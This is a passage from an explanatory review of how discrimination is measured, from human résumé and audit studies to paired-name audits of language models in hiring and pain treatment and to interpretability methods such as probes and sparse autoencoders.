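| Chinese job applicants, Canada | 5.3 (0.7) | 13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
| Pakistani job applicants, Canada | 7.3 (0.9) | 7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| Malay job applicants, Malaysia | 15.2 (1.8) | −24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |
| Arab housing applicants, Sweden | 17.1 (3.3) | 18.2 (3.5) | 1.20 |

Neumark and Rich conclude that the evidence of discrimination in hiring is less robust than it seems. But the gap for Pakistani applicants hardly changed, and it lost statistical significance only because its standard error grew from 0.9 to 7.8 points. Of the seven job estimates that did not hold up, three still pointed to discrimination against the minority. The other four changed sign, only one of them significantly.

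The Malaysian result, which compares Malay applicants with Chinese ones, is hard to accept as it stands. Its ratio of 0.11 implies that employers believe the qualities they can't observe vary nine times as much among Chinese applicants as among Malay applicants. One of the method's assumptions may well have failed, although the check on the slopes found no problem.

The housing results may have held up better because landlords have less to guess at. A landlord mainly wants to know whether a tenant can pay, and an enquiry can state that quite reliably. An employer and its customers will deal with a new worker for months or years, so many things a résumé leaves out could matter.

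### What a name signals

A matched-pair result can be misleading if the employer doesn't read the name as the researcher intended. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) counted 89 correspondence experiments since 1970 that used names to signal race. Researchers had tested how people perceived the names in fewer than one in five of these, and in over a third they reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or another well-known list.

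Gaddis asked 7,881 people in an online survey which race they associated with first names taken from New York birth records, 80 of them Black and 80 White. Without a surname, respondents identified 75.0% of the Black names as Black and 87.3% of the White names as White. Adding a surname common among Black Americans raised the figure for Black names to 82.5%, and adding a typically White one lowered it to 66.5%.

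Recognition also depended on the education of the mothers who chose the names. About 92% of both the children named DaQuan and those named Jabari had Black mothers, but only 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris'. Respondents recognised 91.8% of Black names from the quarter with the least educated mothers, compared with 59.5% from the quarter with the most educated mothers.

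The measured gap shrinks when employers don't recognise the race a name is meant to signal. Suppose employers call back applicants they perceive as Black 4 percentage points less often, and treat an unrecognised Black name like a White one. The measured gap would be 3.7 points for names recognised as Black 91.8% of the time, and 2.4 points for names recognised 59.5% of the time. Gaddis suspects that differences in recognition contributed to the conflicting results of three experiments on college credentials. The one that found no racial discrimination combined generic or White first names with surnames common among Black Americans.

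The most recognisable names may also suggest a lower social class. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) ran five surveys with 11,530 respondents. On average, respondents thought that people with Black names had less education and lower incomes than people with White names. In one survey, respondents also learned what degree each person had, as an employer would from a résumé. They still placed people with Black names in a lower class, although the difference was much smaller for graduates of Ivy League universities.

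It is less clear whether employers act on these associations. The surveys prompted people to think about class, and employers reading résumés get no such prompt. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class from the names. Kline and colleagues found that contact rates barely differed among names of the same race and sex, which also suggests that class had little influence, since such names presumably differ in their class connotations.

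Crabtree and colleagues leave open whether the class signal in names is a flaw. If employers disadvantage Black applicants partly because they assume that Black people are poorer, that assumption is part of how racial discrimination works, and removing the class signal would understate the discrimination. To measure the effect of race apart from class, a researcher needs Black and White names with similar class connotations and has to assume that perceiving someone as Black does not itself change how people perceive their class.

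Researchers can now look up these connotations in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023), which reports ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 336 of the first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. A test with one Black name and one White name therefore measures the effect of those two names, however many pairs it contains. To draw a conclusion about race, a researcher needs many names in each group and a standard error that accounts for differences between names.

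Even a large set of well-chosen names represents only some Black applicants. Gaddis found that 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a first name that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did. An employer may not learn from the others' résumés that they are Black.

### Whether race can be switched

Some scholars object to the idea behind the experiment, even when researchers choose the names well. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes the usual causal account, in which race caused someone's worse treatment if they would have been treated better had only their race been different. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) sets out the objection that race is a social position that shapes schooling, neighbourhood and much else, so imagining that only race changes reduces it to skin colour.

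In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Yale legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and evaluates it, as "cruel" does. A causal effect supplies at most the description. Calling an action discriminatory also requires an account of the social meanings that make up the racial category and a moral theory of what is fair in that setting. This argument goes further than the main complaint of earlier critics, that nobody can manipulate a person's race.

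If a scholarship is for Black students, a paired test of its selection committee would find an enormous gap in favour of Black names, but the size of the gap would not settle whether the scholarship is unjust. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) challenge the common practice of defining the effect of race as the effect of perceived race and then equating that effect with disparate treatment. The philosopher Lily Hu is still developing the argument in a draft chapter, *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena*.

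*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes two of the several answers that defenders of causal methods give. One is that researchers manipulate the decision-maker's perception of race. The other is that race is a bundle of components, some of which researchers can change separately.

In a paired test, the experimenter can easily change the name on a résumé and measure how the decision changes. This measures the effect of a signal of race. It differs from the effect of perceived race because some employers miss the signal. It is also much narrower than the effect of being Black in America, which would include everything that shaped the rest of the résumé.

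Even when a matched-pair estimate is correct, it may not support every conclusion people draw from it. A gap between résumés that differ only in name shows that the name mattered, and in ordinary hiring most people would readily call that wrong. A gap of zero is harder to interpret. If an employer marks down degrees from historically Black colleges, the test will not detect it when both résumés list the same degree.

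### Testers and first-stage decisions

In tests with live applicants, the testers can cause a gap. Heckman compiled job audits from three cities. In Denver, one pair of testers applied for 53 jobs, and only the Black tester got the job in ten cases, while there were no cases where only the White tester did. Another pair applied for 18 jobs, and the White tester was the only one to get the job five times and the Black tester never was. Personal differences between the testers probably explain these results. Matching testers closely on everything else can make such differences matter more, because employers have little else to distinguish them by.

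Heckman concluded that the audits showed only a slight preference for White applicants. That fits the Chicago results, where the White tester alone got the job in 19 of 197 audits and the Black tester alone in nine. In Denver, Black testers did slightly better, with the Black tester alone getting the job in 12 of 145 audits and the White tester alone in seven. The preference was more than slight in Washington, where the White tester alone got the job in 46 of 241 audits and the Black tester alone in 14, a gap of 13 percentage points. The White tester did better in all five Washington pairs.

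Written applications remove the influence of testers, but a callback gap can miss discrimination in the interview or the wage offer. It could also overstate the difference in hiring if employers who give Black applicants fewer callbacks wouldn't have hired many of the other applicants.

Measuring how employers treat applicants doesn't directly show how discrimination affects workers' prospects. Heckman points out that an experiment samples the average firm, whereas discrimination in the market as a whole depends on the marginal firm, the last one whose jobs Black workers need to find work. If enough employers treat Black workers equally, prejudice elsewhere may have little effect on their wages, though they still have to search more to find those employers.

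### When a model makes the decision

Having a language model judge the same file under two names removes all personal differences between applicants, but the test's design can still influence the answers. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that the testing method can have effects about as large as those of demographics.

Heckman and Siegelman's problem becomes much easier to handle. A model can process a file at every level of quality under both names. Instead of a gap at one arbitrary level, the researcher gets two complete curves and can see whether they cross. If w(x) is the share of real applicants with quality x, the average gap for those applicants is

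gap = Σ w(x) × [ P(approval | x, White name) − P(approval | x, Black name) ]

The researcher doesn't have to infer the curves from two or three points, and so can calculate this without assuming that there is a bell curve or that qualifications have the same effect for both groups. If a model gives less weight to a good credit score under a Black name, the curves will show it directly. Neumark's assumptions are needed only to divide the gap into a penalty and an effect of variance.

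Invented profiles may be stronger or weaker than the applications a model will handle. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) instead started from applications to teaching jobs in a large public school district and altered the signals of race and gender. They found moderate disparities by race and gender, which were largely the same across different application materials and task descriptions.

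A researcher with access to a model's internal scores can also avoid the threshold by measuring the margin between the scores for "approve" and "deny", which is continuous. The false gaps in the example arise because a callback is all or nothing. Neumark notes that the problem is simpler for continuous outcomes, such as the price a customer is quoted.

Names remain a problem because a model trained on human writing may well have picked up the class connotations that Crabtree and colleagues measured. It may also recognise race in names where survey respondents miss it, or miss it where they recognise it. Ratings by people are therefore only a starting point, and researchers need to check which names the model they are testing recognises. They can do this with hundreds of names, and can combine each name with different indications of class to see how much of the gap depends on class.

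Testing only first-stage decisions has different limits when a model makes those decisions. If a company uses a model only to decide who gets a phone screen, a test of that decision covers the model's whole task, though not what recruiters do afterwards. The distinction between average and marginal firms may also matter less when many employers use the same model, because an applicant it scores low has fewer other places to apply.

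Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies to models as much as to employers. A model receives only text, so saying that the test measures the effect of a signal is, if anything, more accurate for a model than for a person. Whether that effect is wrongful still depends on the decision's purpose and what the signal means to the people it affects.

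## The case for judging models by paired tests

Supporters of paired tests argue that a model's internal associations with Black names harm an applicant only if they lead the model to reject the applicant or give them a lower score, so auditors should measure those decisions. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, describe their test as a revealed-preference method, after economists' practice of inferring what people want from what they choose. Policymakers can see whether a model scores similar résumés differently, even though they may be unable to tell from its workings how it treats race. Supporters can also cite the finding by Cao and colleagues that association scores are a poor guide to bias in practical tasks.

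A paired test also identifies a cause, which a comparison of real applicants can't do. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate real applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants got the top rating more often than White applicants, but White applicants more often got at least a 4. The groups may have differed in experience or interview skills, so neither comparison showed whether the model favoured anyone. To find out, the researchers had to change the names and other signals in each file and have the model rate it again.

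To run a paired test, the tester only has to send the model text and read its answers, without access to its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) considers such audits essential because they can detect discrimination without evidence of intent, even when nobody can inspect how a system reaches its decisions.

An employer can also run the test on the exact system it plans to use. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, treat readiness for deployment as a property of the whole configured system, including its screening rules, prompts, answer format and permissions. A paired test of that system measures the combined effect of these parts, even if nobody knows which part causes a gap.

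Outsiders usually can't have both of the last two advantages. A researcher can buy access to a model, but a vendor's hiring product may add its own instructions and cut-off scores. Without the vendor's cooperation, the researcher tests only one component of what applicants will face.

### When a model replaces the employer

Because a model processes each request separately, auditors can submit many versions of a single file. They can also check whether the model detects the trait each version is meant to signal. Gaebler and colleagues asked each model to state the applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time.

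Large samples are also cheap. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, collected 58,080 responses from 17 models. The 37,440 responses they paid for cost $14.68 in total, or about 0.04 cents each.

Random output adds noise. Chatbots normally choose each word partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature. Suppose a model approves a certain file with probability p, whatever the name on it. Two versions of the file will then get different answers with probability

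P(split) = 2p(1 − p)

If a model independently gives each application in a pair a favourable decision with probability p, whatever the name, the two decisions will differ by chance 18% of the time when p is 0.9 and 50% of the time when p is 0.5. These differences favour each name equally often, so they leave the average decision gap at zero but make the estimate less precise. Counting every changed decision as bias would therefore be misleading.

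At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word. Gao and colleagues used this setting and treated the decisions as deterministic. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* warns that answers from some commercial services still vary at this setting.

A safer approach is to measure the noise by sending the same prompt repeatedly. Young and Matthews found that one model, Ministral 3 14B, gave different pain ratings in 35% of pairs of identical prompts. When they changed the patient's stated race or sex but kept the same seed, the number that starts the random draws, only 5% of its ratings changed. However, some services ignore the seed, and using the same one did not help for half of the model configurations that accepted it.

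Repeated runs are less useful for estimating the average gap. With N files and k runs of each version,

variance of the gap = (variance between files + variance between runs / k) / N

For a fixed number of requests, this is smallest when k is 1, so an auditor should use most of them on new files and repeat only enough prompts to measure the noise.

A model may also refuse to judge a person or return an unreadable answer. If it refuses more often for one group, dropping those pairs could hide a difference in treatment. Of the 58,080 responses in the pain audit, 70 were invalid, and Young and Matthews checked that the failures did not depend on the patient's identity. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) sent blocked prompts again until the model answered. This completes the dataset but removes failures that real applicants might face.

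Providers can also change a hosted model without notice, and the same model can behave differently on another service. Young and Matthews ran Google's Gemma 3 12B on their own computer and through a commercial service that stored the weights more precisely. The commercial copy recommended a high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often. The software and prompt template also differed, so precision may not be the cause.

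A model that can't do its job may pass a paired test because it treats everyone alike. Webster tested eight AI platforms used for résumé screening and found that several of those with little apparent bias could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. In the pain researchers' pilot, two of four models copied the patient's own pain rating every time the case stated it. Their ratings could not have shown bias, because the models weren't assessing the pain themselves. A paired test therefore needs a second check, in which the auditor changes a relevant qualification or symptom and sees whether the decision changes.

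### Two early audits

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's Claude 2.0 with a method meant to find discrimination before deployment. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no decision scenarios, ranging from loans and visas to organ transplants. They filled each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, for 9,450 prompts. In a second version, a name signalled race and gender.

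They also used the model's probability of answering "yes", which reveals a difference even when both people get the same answer. Their discrimination score is

score = log[p/(1 − p)] for the group − log[p/(1 − p)] for a 60-year-old White man

A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and disfavoured people over 60. The race effects were much smaller when names replaced stated labels, and the effect for Black names was no longer significant.

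These scores assume that "yes" is always the better answer for the person. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found two scenarios where it wasn't, one about blocking a caller and one about suspending an account. Human raters had seen only 29 of the 70 scenarios. Two errors in 70 are unlikely to have changed the overall pattern, but they show that an auditor has to read the scenarios before trusting the average score.

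Gaebler and colleagues obtained teaching applications from a Texas school district through a public records request and kept those of the 801 applicants who had both a résumé and a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and titles. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated the versions. On average, the models rated women higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than White applicants, although the race gaps were smaller in the Mistral models.

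For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, and when they replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the gaps come from post-training, the later stage of training in which developers try to correct biases, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

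### Recent audits of hiring

An and colleagues generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, with education, experience and skills drawn at random from real-world distributions. Each résumé got one randomly chosen name, so the experiment compares large groups rather than pairs. GPT-3.5 scored every résumé from 0 to 100. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

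A test of race alone would have missed most of this. Black women scored 0.16 points above White women, while Black men scored 0.30 points below White men, so the average penalty for Black applicants was only 0.07 points. Small differences in score can also affect who passes a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than similar White men, White women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

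The researchers later added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). All five models favoured women, and most penalised Black men.

The audit by Gao and colleagues is closer to a true paired test, with 24,024 Black-White pairs across 6,006 real job postings. Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, by 2.12 percentage points. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results would no longer be significant after a correction for testing 14 models. The other four showed no significant race gap.

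GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku, and the other two showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in post-training, but they tested only one model from 2023, so they have little evidence about that generation. A model's age explains only part of the variation. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, 3.01 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had almost none.

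As in the mortgage test, effects in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, with about 2,180 favouring the Black name and about 1,460 favouring the White name.

Roy and colleagues tested four models with 210 résumés and 14 job descriptions and found little or no name bias, including for Indian surnames associated with protected castes. They also compared six ways of asking for a judgement, such as pass/fail decisions, scores and rankings. Scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass/fail answers did, so the answer format can affect how useful a screening system is as well as how fair it is.

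### An audit of pain management

Doctors in the United States treat Black and Hispanic patients' pain less fully than White patients' pain, and a model trained on medical writing might do the same. Young and Matthews tested this in November 2026 with 17 models in 24 configurations, which varied settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering. Their main evidence comes from running 17 of the configurations on 50 cases written by a clinician. Each case described one of eight patients, covering four races and two sexes, and signalled identity with either a stated label or a first name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid, and at what dose. Each configuration and type of signal gave 150 pairs comparing each identity with a White man.

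None of the study's 1,386 comparisons, which included six further cases, was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pain ratings provide positive evidence of similar treatment. In the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 average differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point, and all 238 were equivalent to zero within half a point.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. Of the 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid, 229 were equivalent to zero within 10 percentage points, but only 170 were within 5 points. So in some configurations, a patient's identity could still change the chance of an opioid offer by several points.

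When the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons only within each configuration, six differences remained. All six came from prompts that stated the patient's race and favoured Black patients, who received pain ratings about 0.15 to 0.17 points higher than White men or were offered opioids about 10 percentage points more often.

The six further cases showed how a single name can create a false pattern. Gemma 3 appeared to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than that of White men. Most of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's.

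### Why the audits disagree

Three other hiring audits add to the disagreement. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) found that models preferred White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. The models tested turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. The full paper, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), reports more than three million such comparisons.

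*FAIRE* (2025) found that the favoured group varied by model. GPT-4o scored Asian résumés highest, while Llama 3.3 70B penalised them the most. Gerszberg and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They found the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men and rated women as more qualified, but most of the models recommended lower pay for women.

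| Audit | Models | Signal | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | Labels or names | Probability of "yes" | Favours women and people who are not White |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Eight, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral | Names, pronouns and titles | Rating from 1 to 5 | Favours women and, in general, minorities |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Text-matching models | Names | Similarity to job description | Strongly favours White names |
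| VoxDev | Five, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | Names | Score from 0 to 100 | Favours women; most models penalise Black men |
| *FAIRE* | Several, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Race added to résumé | Scores and rankings | Varies by model |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Older chat models | Names or pronouns | Hiring, rating and pay | Favours women in hiring, usually men in pay |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and 13 later models | Names | Yes or no | GPT-3.5 favours White and male names; later models favour Black and female names or neither |
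| Roy and colleagues | Four | Names | Six answer formats | Little or no bias |
| Young and Matthews | 17, in 24 configurations | Labels or names | Pain rating and opioids | Mostly no difference; a few results favour Black patients |

Differences between models explain some of this. The text-matching models in Wilson and Caliskan's audit measure similarity and don't follow instructions to act as a hiring manager. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models the same files and prompt and still found race gaps in both directions.

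But the choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because three audits of GPT-3.5 reached different results. Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured women and minorities, An and colleagues found that it favoured women but penalised Black men, and Gao and colleagues found that it favoured White and male names. The three audits may have tested different versions of GPT-3.5, but *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé audits of the same version. One found extensive race and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

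The way a prompt signals race also affects the result. Stating a person's race changed Claude 2.0's answers more than implying it with a name did, and the six surviving differences in the pain audit all involved labels. Young and Matthews suggest, but did not test, that training may have taught models to be careful when a prompt mentions race. If so, a label would lead to more favourable treatment of minorities than a name that only hints at race.

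The results on hiring and pay show that the direction of bias can reverse depending on the outcome measured, even when the models and files stay the same. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which studied a Japanese setting, suggests that the framing of the task and gendered language in job descriptions could also change which gender a model favours.

When a model is asked to choose between two candidates in one prompt, the order in which they are listed also affects its choice. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time, but the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. An auditor who always listed the woman in that position would mistake the effect of order for a very large gender gap.

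Most published audits differ in several of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. Supporters of paired tests can reply that audits of different systems need not agree, just as two employers need not have the same gap. The two audits of the same GPT-3.5 version are more troubling, because an employer choosing that model could have found published support for either conclusion. The employer's own files and prompt might have produced a third result, so published audits are a poor substitute for testing the system the employer will use.

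### Cases outside the sample

One objection is that a paired test covers only the cases someone thought to include. A model might treat sales applicants equally but discriminate among nursing applicants, or react to a name only when the résumé has a gap in employment. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other uses and recommend auditing each one separately.

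The supporters' reply is to draw the test cases at random from the files the system will really handle. Rare combinations then appear in the sample about as often as they do in practice. Suppose changing the name would alter the decision in a share r of these files. The chance of seeing no altered decisions in n files is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

r ≈ 3/n

If an employer tests 3,000 randomly chosen files with a deterministic system and no decision changes, it can be 95% confident that this pair of names affects fewer than about 0.1% of its files. If only 60 of those files came from nurses, the limit for nurses would be about 5%, and the employer would need to test more of their files before drawing a firm conclusion about them.

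Drawing cases this way requires access to real applications, which outsiders rarely have. Tamkin and colleagues regarded tests in specific real-world applications as the gold standard. They saw their invented scenarios as a complement, useful for studying many possible uses at once.

Testers also have to repeat the test when the system or the applicants change. Writing new résumés by hand for every update would be slow, so Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues propose having language models write them in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026). Most of these researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They warn that a model could accidentally change a candidate's apparent qualifications while adding the signal, or favour résumés in its own style when it also does the scoring. To prevent this, they suggest writing a neutral résumé first, adding the signal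 in a separate step, and having a model from a different family score the result.

It is uncertain how much changing a system affects its gaps between groups. In the pain audit, turning reasoning on or off often changed a model's ratings and opioid decisions for everyone, but only one difference between patient groups changed significantly. In hiring, race gaps varied much more from one model to another. Employers therefore have more reason to retest after switching models than after changing a single setting, although one audit of pain treatment does not show that settings are harmless in hiring.

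Retesting works only if someone knows that the system has changed and tests it before using it on applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann created a large racial gap in Gemma's mortgage decisions by changing the instructions, so a lender would have to retest the system after any rewording, including one that a branch manager made without telling anyone.

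## The case for inspecting internal representations

A lender can retest its system after every known change, but it can't test every instruction someone might later write. A hiring prompt with ten optional sentences has 1,024 versions before anyone rewords a sentence or adds a résumé. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, doubt that careful instructions can ensure fair decisions across so many prompts. They expect a model to represent race similarly across many prompts. If so, an auditor who examines that representation learns something about prompts that nobody has tested. However, Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that a new prompt format could change how a model represented race.

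A second argument is that developers can equalise a model's decisions without removing the associations that made them unequal. Output audits assume that outputs are "a faithful window" into a model's associations, as *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) puts it. If a model only suppresses an association, later training might bring it back.

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov trained RoBERTa, an earlier language model, to predict people's occupations from short biographies. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model was right about women than about men, and correlated this gap with the share of women in the occupation. The correlation was 0.76 after training on the original biographies, in which about 15% of software engineers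 were women, and 0.32 after training on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The researchers then froze all of this second model except its last layer, which turns activations into a predicted occupation. Retraining that layer on the original data raised the correlation to 0.70.

A probe had given some warning of how much bias would return, though it was worse at identifying the fairest model. The researchers scored how easily a probe could learn to predict gender from each model's activations. The original model scored 4.12 and the balanced one 3.57, not a significant difference. A third model, trained on biographies without names or gendered words, scored 1.70, and retraining its last layer barely changed its correlation. But that correlation was already 0.70, so on this measure the third model ended up no fairer than the balanced one.

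In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained only the last layer on balanced data and left RoBERTa unchanged. The correlation was 0.15, so a system's decisions can become much fairer without any change to its internal representations.

This problem matters outside the laboratory because companies often train models further on their own data. Tripathy and Buckmann made Gemma, a model with 12 billion parameters, discriminate in mortgage decisions by training only 5,888 added parameters. However, training on biased data could also bias a model that started without such associations, so neither experiment shows how much the retained associations contributed.

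The third argument is that inspecting internal representations can help auditors reduce the bias they find. A paired test can find a gap without showing what in the model produces it. If auditors can find the responsible part of the activations, they can try to change it, as Karvonen and Marks did when they reduced racial and gender gaps in hiring to under 2.5 percentage points.

How much an audit supports these arguments depends on its method. Some methods only detect a pattern in the model's internal representations, while others change the representations and observe the effect on the model's decision.

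### The word-embedding association test

Before today's language models, researchers commonly represented each word by one fixed list of numbers, called a word embedding, learned from large amounts of text. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) found that embeddings learned from web text reproduced a range of human biases that psychologists had measured with the Implicit Association Test. The test times how quickly people sort words into paired categories.

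The version for embeddings compares two sets of target words with two sets of attribute words. In an example from *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), the targets are mathematical words such as "algebra" and artistic words such as "poetry", and the attributes are male and female words. The calculation has three steps:

1. Measure how closely two words point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1: cos(w, a) = (w · a) / (‖w‖ ‖a‖), where ‖w‖ is the length of w.
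2. Score each target word: s(w) = average cosine with the male words − average cosine with the female words.
3. Compare the two target sets: d = (average s for mathematics − average s for arts) / standard deviation of s over all target words.

Suppose two mathematical words score 0.12 and 0.08, and two artistic words score −0.02 and −0.06. The averages differ by 0.14, the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.084, and the effect size d is 1.67. If all four scores were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.67. A large effect size therefore means the two sets separate cleanly, even if the associations are weak.

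To test significance, the researcher pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and counts how often a split gives a larger difference than the original split.

A language model's activations for a word change with the surrounding text, so no single list of numbers represents the word. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) handles this by running each word alone through the model BERT, calculating d at every layer and averaging the results. But a name alone may have a different activation from the same name in a mortgage file.

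A positive result supports the claim that the model's numbers link these particular words in a stereotyped way, but a null result can't prove that a stereotype is absent, as *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof that the test systematically overestimates bias. In the occupation experiment, Orgad and colleagues tried a version of the test adapted to language models. It gave 0.22, 0.22 and 0.23 for the three models that had scored 4.12, 3.57 and 1.70 on the probe, so it would not have revealed the differences the probe found.

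### Probes and control tasks

To train a probe for race, an auditor records the activation h for many files and labels each file with the group its name signals. A common kind of probe, logistic regression, then learns a list of weights w and a constant c such that

P(Black name | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + c))

is high for files with Black names and low for those with White names. The auditor measures its accuracy on files left out of the training.

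High accuracy can come from the probe instead of the model, because a flexible probe may simply memorise which names belong to which group. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed also training a probe on a task that it can learn only by memorising. For example, an auditor could give each first name a random label and train a second probe to predict it. Then

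selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that is 95% accurate on race and 90% accurate on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points and may have memorised the names. If its accuracy on random labels were 55%, its selectivity would be 40 points, which is much better evidence that the model organises names by race. Hewitt and Liang found that simple probes for labelling parts of speech were more selective than multi-layer ones of similar accuracy. Another safeguard is to test the probe on names it was not trained on.

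A selective probe shows that a simple rule can recover race, or something correlated with it, from the activations. Since many Black names also suggest a lower social class, a probe trained on names could be partly detecting class.

### Differences between group means

With matched files, an auditor can skip the classifier and find a direction as the mortgage study did:

μ = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ with Black name − hᵢ with White name)

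Because the two versions of each file differ only in the name, the name must have caused the difference.

The same method works for concepts other than race. Fuentes and Mueller used it to build their expertise direction e from sentences by self-described experts and beginners. A user's position along it is

expertise score = h · e / ‖e‖

Calling this direction "expertise" is at first only a guess, because the two sets of sentences may also differ in tone or confidence. The researchers therefore checked whether the score varied with facts about the user that should be related to expertise. The score was higher for users in a relevant profession than for those in an unrelated one, and higher for adults than for children.

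### Sparse autoencoders

Association tests, probes and group means all require the auditor to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a long list of candidate features, which the auditor can search for unexpected ones. It is a small network trained on a model's activations. Its first half turns an activation x into a list of feature values z, and its second half tries to rebuild x from them:

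z = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₂z + b₃

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ × (sum of the values in z)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and training adjusts the numbers in the W's and b's to make the loss as small as possible. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, so most values in z end up at zero. This second penalty reflects the idea that a model may represent thousands of concepts while a given piece of text involves only a few.

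The features come without labels, so researchers usually show another language model some texts that strongly activate a feature and some that don't, and ask it what the first group has in common. They then check whether the suggested label predicts the feature's values on other texts.

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in some large evaluations. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In one, with 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than those that used the activations directly. In the other, four simpler methods were more accurate at detecting 500 concepts. This isn't surprising, since the autoencoder's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activation. But in both evaluations the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are more useful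 for discovering unknown concepts, and suggest using them to find out which features of an application affect a model's decisions. For instance, an auditor might learn that a hiring model reacts to military service without having thought to test for it.

A feature that is more active for one group is a candidate for further tests. Failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks that concept, as Tripathy and Buckmann's unsuccessful search for a race feature in Gemma shows.

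### Steering

None of the methods described so far can show that a model uses the information they find. Supporters of representation audits reply that auditors can test this by changing the activations, letting the model finish its computation, and checking whether the decision changes.

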